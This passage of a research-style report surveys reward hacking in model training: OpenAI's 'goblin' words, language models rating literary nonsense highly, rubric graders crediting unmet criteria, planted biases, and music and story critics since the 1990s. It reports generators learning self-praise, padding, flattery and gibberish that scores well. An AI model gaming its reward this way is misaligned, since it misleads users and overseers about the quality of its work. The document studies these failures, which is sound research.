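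OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid them.

According to OpenAI, a single "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming", so a reviewer who read one answer at a time could reasonably have approved every answer that contained one. The evidence is better than in most accounts of exploitation because OpenAI could examine the reward itself instead of guessing from the outputs.

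### Did GPT-5 learn to write for other models?

The next case is less certain because the evidence comes from outside OpenAI. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised writing with "literary depth and rhythm" (Fortune, 2025). Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, thought much of the model's literary prose made little sense, but he found that language models rated such prose highly. He concluded that OpenAI had in effect optimised GPT-5 to impress other language models rather than human readers.

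The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes how Heilig repeated and extended the tests on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He began with a plain scene of a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote more and more extreme versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate their literary quality out of ten. The most extreme versions were close to nonsense, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even when they reasoned before answering.

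These tests support a claim about how the models judge prose. A generator trained to raise such ratings could easily do so by piling up ominous nouns. But the tests don't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5 that way, because we can't infer from the ratings what rewards the company used.

Other explanations fit the ratings too. Language models learn from a lot of admired writing that is dense with imagery, so a model might associate dense imagery with quality even without reward training. That association could lead it both to write such prose and to rate it highly.

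Some models with quite different training have a related weakness. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small, openly available models on which of two texts, one of them scrambled, was "more creative". One model trained on preferences chose the scrambled text 60% of the time, and most of the others chose by position. At least two of the models improved when asked which text was "better", so the word "creative" seems to have been part of the problem.

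In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum blamed the model's "light nonsense" on its temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. Temperature could explain odd phrases in GPT-5's own stories, but not why language models would rate nonsense highly when someone else wrote it.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, agreed that processes with little human oversight could be exploited but doubted that people are so different. He may be right, since obscure writing has impressed human readers before. Giving the same sentences to a group of readers would test this directly.

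Heilig's inference is plausible, and the goblins show that OpenAI's rewards could encourage a style nobody had asked for. But OpenAI traced the goblins by examining a particular reward, and Heilig had no access to the rewards. After he published the first tests, he also noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had trained it to recognise them. If so, his results are harder to interpret, because a model could pass the published test and still rate new nonsense highly.

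### Why faulty rules are easier to handle

Generators also exploit hand-written rules, but designers have a better chance of predicting how. If a rule counts three different notes in a bar as a motif, anyone reading it can guess that a generator might fill its bars with three different notes. With trained critics, designers have learned from experience to look for some faults, such as padding and self-praise in writing and repeated chords in live accompaniment. But no one would have known from the LitBench votes, or from the aim of sounding nerdy, to test for "galactic" or "goblin" in particular.

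People can't find these faults by reading the critic's weights. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead inferred a critic's preferences from its scores on 50 pairs of answers. It generated possible explanations for the scores and discarded those that failed a test on altered answers. This left six preferences that a generator might exploit, including a liking for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. The method can only explain pairs that somebody has collected, so 50 pairs of ordinary answers may not reveal that a critic overrates galactic stories.

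A trained critic is also harder to repair than a set of hand-written rules. Mira and colleagues could delete the two rules that didn't suit their folk dance, but a trained critic has no separate rule about goblins to delete. According to *BiasReducer* (2026), existing methods either retrain the critic or apply a fixed correction for one bias that the designer already knows about.

Newer methods make smaller changes inside the critic. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) found and suppressed the units in the network that respond to a given bias, editing less than 2% of the total. This reduced several biases at once without making the critic worse overall, but somebody had to name the biases beforehand. *BiasReducer* instead learns which attributes a critic is sensitive to, such as length and confidence, and chooses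 which to correct for each new set of answers. It made five critics more accurate on three tests, by 7 to 18 percentage points on average. Those tests used existing answers, though, and Baldo and colleagues' retrained critic suggests that a generator might still find something else to exploit.

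## Using a language model to mark work against written criteria

Rubric rewards, in which a language model marks work against written criteria, are meant to avoid two problems with other reward signals. A trained critic has no list of rules to correct, and hand-written rules cover only what a program can detect. With a rubric, a designer who notices too many goblins in the output can add a criterion about goblins without changing the others. Chen and colleagues argue that splitting quality into criteria makes it practical to check work that has no automatic test.

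### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the usual arithmetic. Each prompt comes with $k$ criteria, and criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$. The grader's verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

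Dividing the earned points by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave common mistakes a weight of 0.9 and worded these criteria so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short story about Ruth, who returns a library book forty years late. In one story, *The Fine*, Ruth walks through a lovingly described old library, argues with the librarian about what she owes, pays and goes home. Another, *The Loan*, is plainly written and has no dialogue, but its last line reveals that Ruth's missing brother borrowed the book and she kept it so he would have a reason to come back.

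| Criterion | Weight | *The Fine* | *The Loan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending changes how the reader sees the opening | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Ruth wants something, and something stands in her way | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| The setting is vivid | 0.7 | yes | no |
| The idea is original | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| The story contains dialogue | 0.3 | yes | no |
| The story doesn't state its moral | 0.9 | yes | yes |

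Each story gets 3.6 of the 4.6 points, a reward of 0.78. The points *The Fine* gains for setting and dialogue exactly offset those it loses for lacking an ending, though I doubt many readers would call the two stories equal.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to such sums because quite different sets of verdicts can earn the same reward. Fixed points also ignore how well a criterion separates the responses the generator is currently writing. Their alternative borrows from exam scoring and treats each verdict as evidence about a response's overall quality. In the standard form of this model, a response of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

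$$P(c_j=1)=\sigma\bigl(a_j(\theta-b_j)\bigr)$$

where $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. If $a_j$ is 2, raising the quality from $b_j$ to one unit above it raises the probability from 50% to 88%. If $a_j$ is 0.2, the same improvement raises it only to 55%, so meeting that criterion is weak evidence of quality. A trained network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

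The method assumes that better responses are more likely to meet each criterion. That is reasonable for a medical answer that should give the correct dose, but doubtful for a story. A criterion against stating the moral would count against Aesop's fables, and one requiring dialogue would count against many good stories. Sibley similarly argued that a feature can help one work and hurt another.

A designer can also give the grader the whole rubric and have it return a single score from 1 to 10, instead of calculating the score from separate marks for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, but the single score doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

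### Early results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on medical and scientific questions, not on writing. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini used them to grade a small model's responses during training. The medical version was evaluated on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, where the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a grader's 1-to-10 score given without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than criteria written for each question because it left out things that mattered for particular questions.

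The source of the criteria also mattered. In a separate comparison on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training on a bare score gave a result of 23.9%. Training on rubrics written by a model gave 32.0% when the model had no reference answer and 35.9% when it had one. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so a model with a reference answer could write criteria about as useful as theirs.

A story prompt, such as one about Ruth and her library book, has no reference answer. If a model derived its criteria from one admired story, they would mostly describe that story. Criteria written in advance could also penalise a good idea that nobody had anticipated.

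### When the grader gives credit too easily

A rubric score can rise because the grader credits criteria that the response hasn't met. It can also rise because the response meets more of the criteria while getting worse in ways that the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, separates these problems in medicine and science. The study doesn't cover the arts, but it is the most careful available evidence on how rubric rewards fail.

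The researchers trained the same small model separately with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, they compared each grader's verdicts with the majority verdict of the three-model panel described earlier. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each field.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three panel models. If the grader newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models rejected the same four, the share would be 40%.

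| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the whole panel rejected nearly two-thirds of the criteria that the grader newly credited. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader kept most of its improvement to the end.

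Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a criterion as the whole. In our rubric, that would mean giving full credit because Ruth wants something, although nothing stands in her way. In 35%, the grader credited something that the response only implied or left out. In a story, this could be a change of meaning at the end that the text never suggests. In 29%, it accepted a loose match, as a grader might by calling a setting vivid because the story has a lot of description.

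The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the better one, but the proportion of each kind of mistake was nearly the same for both. A better grader therefore seems to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with medical and scientific experts, and so did GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may therefore have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at about 75, so its rising error rate is harder to attribute to the panel's mistakes.

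### Planting a bias to see when a generator finds it

An ordinary grader has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a generator is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite reports of flattery, self-praise and excessive length from several systems trained on rubrics, including Rubric Anchors, a system from 2025. To study such faults separately, they planted one bias at a time. One grader marked each response against the rubric, while another checked for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present:

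$$r_{\text{training}}=r_{\text{rubric}}+0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The features were specific words, blessings, self-praise and a specific format. Tracking the bonus and the rubric score separately shows when the generator starts to get the bonus in ways that lower its rubric score.

The researchers tried each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health. The generator exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the rewarded behaviour was so rare that the generator needed more training to learn it.

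In the instruction-following runs, exploitation of particular words began at step 116, of the format at step 301 and of self-praise at step 478. This order matched how strongly each feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps. Compared with responses that lacked the feature, the odds of a response being good were 1.09 times as high if it contained the rewarded words, 0.86 times as high if it used the format and 0.53 times as high if it praised itself.

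This fits the account of the goblins, which tended to appear in playful writing. But self-praise appeared in worse responses, and the generator still learned to exploit it. A designer who had checked the outputs at step 400 would have found little wrong. A planted bonus is simpler than a natural bias, so these step counts may not apply to ordinary graders.

### When the rubric leaves something out

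Even a perfect grader can only apply the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The judges without the rubric also scored individual qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

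The mix of criteria may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the grader to check facts or penalised unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of the others it met fell slightly. The answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and included more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and they didn't test whether training on a more balanced rubric would remove the problem.

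The comparison has another weakness. The judges without the rubric still received general instructions to score conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This probably made them harder on long answers than an unprompted reader would be, but it can't explain the increase in false claims.

A rubric for stories could easily have the same imbalance, even though stories have no medical facts to get wrong. It is easier to list what a story should contain than all the ways it can become tedious. Five of the six criteria for Ruth's story require something to be present, and none penalises padding.

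Rubric training doesn't always make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model trained to follow detailed instructions, using an average of about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. The model's rubric score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became 33% shorter. The criteria described most of what the user had asked for, so the model may have had less to gain by adding material.

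### How adding up the marks makes matters worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the same reversal to the weighted sum. A model that misses the most important criterion can make up the points by meeting several easy ones, as *The Fine* did. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", a medical model trained on such a sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

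The researchers kept the criteria but changed how they combined the verdicts. In one version, they grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its criteria. Their full method also rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition (such as delaying urgent care) that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains.

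The table gives two scores out of 100. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

| Medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on the sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
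| Trained on rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Trained on one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Having the grader read the whole list and give one score worked as well as the full method. This suggests that the loss comes from rewarding each criterion separately, and that strict groups aren't the only remedy. None of these methods restored appropriateness to its level before training.

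The missing criteria still mattered. Adding one general criterion to the summed rubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. This criterion required the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. A designer would therefore do well to check both what a rubric omits and how its marks combine.

For the stories about Ruth, the designer could put the ending and the obstacle in one group, the setting and the dialogue in another, and the original idea and unstated moral in a third. *The Loan* would still earn 3.6 points, because it meets every criterion in two groups and none in the other. *The Fine* would lose its point for the obstacle because it lacks the ending, and its reward would fall from 0.78 to 0.57. The better story would then get the higher reward, but only because the groups happen to suit it. The parts of a story often don't depend on one another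 as the steps of an emergency consultation do, yet a story with a superb ending and no obstacle would earn nothing for its plot.

The paper also describes a way to find such faults before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Someone designing a story rubric could run a similar test by adding a passing mention of the smell of old books or deleting the last line of *The Loan*.

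### Hiding some of the criteria

Another remedy is to leave some criteria out of the reward at random, so that a generator benefits less reliably from aiming at any one of them. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that hiding criteria at random helps because it makes the reward for narrow tricks less steady, even though it doesn't change the criteria's relative importance on average. Suppose one response beats the others by 3 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion independently has an even chance of being hidden, both responses have an average advantage of 1.5 points. But the first response's advantage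 has a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.87 for the second. The generator should learn the trick more slowly from this noisier signal.

The researchers tested this on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much to run, marked responses to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the marks Claude gave rose and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Between steps 400 and 600, Claude gave the largest model trained without dropout an average of 28.2% in medicine and 50.4% in science. Hiding about half the criteria raised those averages to 30.1% and 57.4%.

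Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The best scores during training were similar with and without dropout, so someone who checked regularly with a stronger grader and stopped training at the peak might do nearly as well without it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because the generator still earns the reward when only one of them is hidden. If a story rubric asked for both "vivid" and "evocative" description, hiding each independently with probability one half would hide both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they grouped similar criteria and hid them together.

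### What happened when the task was writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained models to write, with much better results than in medicine. Two language models, neither shown a rubric, compared writing from before and after training. One preferred the trained model's writing in 292 of 300 pairs and the other in 266. A general appropriateness score rose by 16.0 points with the summed rubric and by 24.3 with the rewritten groups.

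The paper doesn't settle the reason, but suggests that writing models may integrate added material into the text instead of attaching it at the end. The untrained model also had more room to improve in writing, where its appropriateness score was lower than in any other domain. That score is based on four criteria, which cover things like answering the main request and avoiding repetition, and doesn't measure literary quality. The judges were also language models, and Motwani and colleagues got less encouraging results with a fixed story rubric.

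In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a grader that compares two pieces of writing. It starts with general principles of writing and adds specific ones for the prompt and the two pieces. It then writes a critique and scores each piece from 0 to 10. The researchers trained the grader on about 10,000 pairs with existing human preferences, rewarding it when it scored the preferred piece higher. The specific principles work like a rubric written for each comparison, but nobody reviews them before they affect the reward.

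During training, the generator wrote a group of responses to a prompt, and one was chosen at random as the reference. A response that beat the reference got a reward of 1, and any other got −1. Groups in which nearly all the responses won or nearly all lost were skipped, because they offered little to learn from and might reflect an unusual reference.

They compared this generator with one trained on an ordinary critic. Both started from the same model.

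| | Ordinary critic | Pairwise grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Average length of appended explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Score on the researchers' own writing test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Score on WritingBench, out of 10 | 8.87 | 8.29 |

The appended explanations praised the response or argued that it met the user's requirements. They took up about 22% of the average response from the generator trained on the ordinary critic, and 4% from the one trained on the pairwise grader. Training on the pairwise grader seems to have reduced them, but the runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. The grader was less accurate than the ordinary critic at predicting human preferences in creative writing (57.5% against 64.7%) but gave better results in training, which is another reason not to choose a critic by held-out accuracy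 alone.

More worryingly, WritingBench, which marks responses against criteria specific to each prompt, failed to penalise an obvious fault. Jia and colleagues noticed that the generator trained on the ordinary critic had begun to write largely unreadable gibberish, yet it got the highest WritingBench score of all the models they tested.

People also compared 166 pairs of responses from two related models that had started from a version already trained on examples. They preferred the model trained with the pairwise grader 28 times and the one trained with the ordinary critic 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated the other 120 pairs as equal.

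### Does a rubric make the goal legible?

Gunjal and colleagues present rubrics as a transparent alternative to opaque critics. The claim has some merit, because people can read the criteria before training starts. For example, anyone could have counted how many of Mahmoud and colleagues' criteria rewarded added content.

But a criterion such as "the setting is vivid" affects training only through the grader's verdicts, and the grader learned what counts as vivid from data. *Autorubric* similarly describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. The choice of grader matters even for factual subjects. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the same medical rubrics, overall quality fell about twice as far under the weaker grader as under the stronger one.

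The difference between what a criterion says and how a language model applies it is probably larger in the arts than elsewhere. The language models in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study, for example, marked down unusual stories. If a grader applied the criterion "the idea is original" in that way, it would reward conventional stories, and a designer could not tell from reading the rubric.

Humour has the same difficulty. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to improve a language model's jokes by training it on GPT-4.1's ratings. Someone in the comments proposed a stricter criterion, under which everything before the last sentence must be setup and the last sentence must contain a single realisation that makes the joke funny. A trial of similar instructions with o4-mini showed how hard it was to get even a tolerable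 judge. This criterion describes the structure of a joke clearly, but the grader still has to judge whether the last sentence is funny.

Designers can revise a criterion when they see how a generator exploits it. The instructions for *AMARIS* (2026), a system that updates rubrics during training, include a sample lesson about a criterion for "wit" that encourages sarcasm. The example is not a reported result, but the problem is plausible. Such revisions, like the penalties that Baldo and colleagues added during training, can only address faults that a person or model has noticed.

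More precise wording also helps, because graders agree more often and a person can check their verdicts. For example, "The setting is vivid" could become "the story mentions at least two sounds or smells in the library". But a generator could satisfy the new criterion by adding a creaking floorboard and a smell of dust to every story. The more precise a criterion is, the less it leaves to the grader, and the more it behaves like a hand-written rule rather than a trained critic.

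The argument for legibility is therefore strongest for criteria about what a story contains, and weakest for criteria that use words such as "vivid" and "original". A designer could test the weaker criteria by asking readers to mark a few dozen stories against each one and comparing their marks with the grader's. If the readers agree with one another but not with the grader, the criterion needs different wording or a different grader. If the readers disagree with one another, the designer has to decide whose idea of "original" the reward should follow.

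## Experiments that trained the same generator with both kinds of score

Most of the faults described so far appeared in systems that used only one kind of score. To compare the two kinds directly, researchers have to train the same generator once with each and judge the results. Several experiments since the 1990s have come close to this, and most favour learned scores, but nearly all changed something besides the score.

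### Jazz responses in the 1990s

The earliest comparison involved programs that trade phrases with a jazz soloist. The soloist plays a call, and the program plays a response. In *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, Spector and Alpern evolved these programs by genetic programming, which breeds new programs mostly from those whose responses score well.

In the 1994 version, the critic applied five criteria from a jazz method book: tonal novelty, rhythmic novelty, the tonal balance of the response, skips between notes and rhythmic coherence. In 1995, Spector and Alpern replaced these criteria with a neural network that judged whether a response was a plausible continuation of the call. As Spector notes in *GenBebop*, the network learned from a small set of Charlie Parker melodies.

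Spector and Alpern did not find the high-scoring music from either critic artistically appealing, according to Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of genetic programming. In one printed example, the program evolved under the neural network responds to the first bar of Parker's "Billie's Bounce" with several times as many notes as the bar contains. Spector and Alpern then combined the rules and the network into a hybrid critic, which gave them their best results. The program evolved under the hybrid responds to the same bar with only a handful of notes.

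These experiments can't show which critic was better, because the programs changed too. The 1994 programs answered four bars with four bars, using operations such as turning a melody upside down or playing it backwards. These operations came from the same method book as the rules, which built musical knowledge into the generator. The 1995 programs answered one bar with one bar and had only general instructions for copying, transposing and repeating. Spector and Alpern also changed how they selected programs for breeding.

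They wanted to separate the quality of a system from the quality of its critic rather than settle the question, so they treated the critic as a part that any user could replace. By that standard, a system succeeds if its music scores well with whatever critic it is given, even if nobody enjoys the music.

### Word overlap and a learned reward for stories

In a better-controlled experiment, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018, *No Metrics Are Perfect*) trained a network to write a short story about five pictures from an online album, usually with one sentence for each picture. They first trained it to predict the words of human stories, then trained copies of it further, each with a different reward.

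Four of the rewards were the standard formulas METEOR, ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr, which score a text mainly by counting the words or word sequences it shares with human examples. These formulas are hand-written, but they contain no rules about plot or even grammar.

The fifth reward was a critic that looks at each sentence together with its picture. The critic and the generator trained in turns. The critic learned to widen the gap between the average score of human stories and the average score of generated ones:

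$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[R(W)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[R(W)]$$

Here $R(W)$ is the critic's score for story $W$. The generator then learned to raise its own scores, which narrowed the gap again.

The table shows how each version scored on three of the formulas. The last column is the share of comparisons in which online workers mistook the generated story for the human one. Five workers judged each of 150 stories.

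| Reward after prediction training | METEOR | ROUGE | CIDEr | Mistaken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
| METEOR | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 | not tested |
| ROUGE | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | not tested |
| BLEU | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| CIDEr | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
| Learned critic | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

The versions trained on METEOR and ROUGE each got the highest score on their own metric, but with text that no reader would accept as a story. The METEOR version wrote sentences such as "We had a great time to have a lot of the," stringing together common words that are likely to occur in any human story. The ROUGE version repeated "we the was a" and "and to the" over and over.

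BLEU and CIDEr failed in a different way, by giving many sensible stories a score close to zero, because two people who write about the same pictures seldom use the same strings of words. One such story, about a good time at a restaurant with delicious food, fitted the theme of the pictures but shared too few phrases with the human version. With so many scores near zero, training on CIDEr didn't even raise the CIDEr score.

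In direct comparisons run by Wang and colleagues, workers preferred stories from the network trained with the learned critic to stories from the one trained on BLEU. They judged the critic-trained network's story more expressive 59.1% of the time and the BLEU-trained network's story more expressive 26.4% of the time, with the rest ties. The results for relevance and concreteness were similar. This improvement would have been hard to see from METEOR scores, which were only 0.2 points higher for the critic-trained network than for the network with no further training.

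The experiment is strong evidence against using word overlap as a reward for stories. It is weaker evidence against hand-written scores in general, because the formulas were designed to evaluate translations, summaries and captions. Someone writing rules for stories would probably require grammatical sentences, and that rule alone would have excluded both kinds of nonsense.

The learned reward had two further advantages. Like a discriminator, it kept adapting to the generator's latest stories, while the formulas stayed fixed. Its training also gave the generator a bonus for less probable wording, which helps preserve variety. The researchers don't describe such a bonus for the formulas. A fairer test would have let someone revise the formulas during training and given every version the same bonus.

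The test of whether a story looks human also favors a critic that was trained to tell human stories from generated ones. A more ordinary discriminator trained for the same purpose did nearly as well, at 34.3%. The direct comparisons are better evidence because they measured expressiveness and relevance, which the critic wasn't trained to detect.

Male characters appeared about twice as often as female ones in the human-written training stories, but 3.44 times as often in the generated ones. Parties also became more common relative to weddings. Wang and colleagues don't trace either change to the critic, and prediction training may have caused both.

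### Rules and learned critics on Bach duets

The best-known comparison in music used RL-Duet, a system that learned from Bach how to add a second part to a melody. Jiang and colleagues replaced rules with learned critics because lists of rules are incomplete and their rules conflict. For example, a rule against flat melodies rewards random jumps, while another rule rewards repetition.

One experiment compared three versions of the same generator. The first had learned only to predict Bach's notes, the second was trained on Sequence Tutor's rules, and the third was trained on the average score of six learned critics. The researchers used several critics because a single network may give absurdly high scores to some dull passages, and critics that assess the music differently are less likely to make the same mistake.

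The next table shows how much each version's music differed from Bach's on average. The pitch count is per bar, and the last row gives the time between the starts of successive notes.

| | Bach | Prediction only | Rules | Learned critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch count per bar | 3.25 | −0.90 | +0.96 | +0.12 |
| Size of pitch intervals | 4.57 | +3.01 | −1.13 | −0.48 |
| Time between notes | 3.84 | +0.82 | −0.46 | −0.09 |

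Music from the learned critics was closest to Bach on all three measures. Music from prediction training was slightly closer in its mix of note lengths, with a distance of 0.039, compared with 0.042 for the learned critics and 0.043 for the rules.

But these measures favour the learned critics, which had been trained to predict Bach's notes. A good accompaniment could have four pitches in a bar where Bach typically has three. The table therefore compares the versions on similarity to Bach rather than on musical quality.

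In a listening test, 125 people cast 2,000 votes on pairs of eight-second excerpts, and 58.42% of the votes favored the version trained with learned critics over the version trained on prediction. The preference was stronger among people with more musical experience. Jiang and colleagues left the version trained on rules out of the test because some of its music was obviously bad, with large leaps and repetitions that didn't fit the rhythm.

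They also suggest that the music was probably bad because they had taken the rules' weights directly from Sequence Tutor, whose developers had tuned them for single melodies written by a different network. None of those rules concerned how two parts sound together, which is the main concern in a duet. Mira and colleagues later showed how much the choice of rules can matter, when new rules for their folk dance earned a much higher rating than Sequence Tutor's. A composer who spent a week writing and weighting rules for Bach duets might have produced a much better hand-written score.

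Both versions also mixed hand-written and learned rewards. The rule version received a reward from one of the learned critics, just as Sequence Tutor received one from its reference model. The learned version kept one hand-written rule, which subtracted a point when a note repeated too often. Since repeated notes were the main fault of prediction training, that rule may explain some of the preference in the listening test. Testing a version without that rule would have shown how much the critics contributed.

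Learned critics can also be as narrow as rules. *NotaGen* (2025) criticises rewards based on music theory as inflexible and objects to rewards made for one style, and it counts RL-Duet among the systems with these limits. A critic trained on Bach is no more useful for composing Galician dances than rules drawn from Bach's counterpoint. *SMART* (2025) used a broader critic, which predicts people's average rating of recorded music, to train a system that writes notes. The paper acknowledges that an average rating ignores differences in taste.

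### Written criteria and trained critics since 2025

Recent experiments in creative writing mostly compare critics trained on preferences with language models that follow written criteria. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, tested both on Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. Their critic learned from 7,896 pairs of greetings. A group of language models supplied the preferences, with some arguing for or against a greeting before another reached a verdict. The other score came from a language model that judged each greeting by principles of good writing. The researchers refined its instructions by testing it on deliberately bad greetings.

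Human experts then judged whether each greeting was excellent. Some versions of the generator had trained on example greetings before reinforcement learning, and others had not.

| Training | Common greetings | Other greetings |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Examples, then trained critic | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Examples, then judge with principles | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Judge with principles, no examples | 95.0% | 92.4% |

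Wei and colleagues conclude that training with the judge produces better greetings. The best model trained this way did score highest, but when training with both rewards started from the same model, the trained critic did slightly better. The judge's clearer advantage is that it worked without the examples, whereas training with the critic alone never became stable. All the differences between the two rewards are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

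Greetings are also short and conventional. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, using stories of about 1,000 words. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, both wrote and graded the stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, stood in for a human expert whose time is too limited to assess every story. Opus wrote a detailed assessment of a story, then scored it out of 100.

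The researchers wanted to find out how well the small grader could replace the expert. They first trained the generator directly on Opus's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score by 39 points. They then measured how much of that gain other methods could recover:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{gain in Opus's score with the small grader}}{39}$$

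In one method, Opus wrote a rubric for the small grader after reading ten stories, along with its own and the small grader's assessments of them. The researchers made 20 such rubrics at a time, kept the three whose scores agreed best with Opus's, and averaged their scores. When the generator began to exploit the grader, they stopped training, collected new assessments and wrote new rubrics. In the other method, they trained the small grader to reproduce Opus's full assessments, and repeated this as the generator changed.

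| What the small grader received | Share recovered | Assessments, relative to direct training |
|---|---|---|
| General grading instructions | 8% | used only to check progress |
| Rubrics | up to 35% | about 1/50 |
| Training on Opus's assessments | about 80% | as few as 1/20 |
| Training on more assessments | 100% | about 1/3 |

The rubrics added about 14 points, and the trained grader added between 31 and 39. The trained grader used more data, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the rubrics stopped helping after the first round of revision. Once the generator had learned to exploit the small grader, new instructions did little to correct it.

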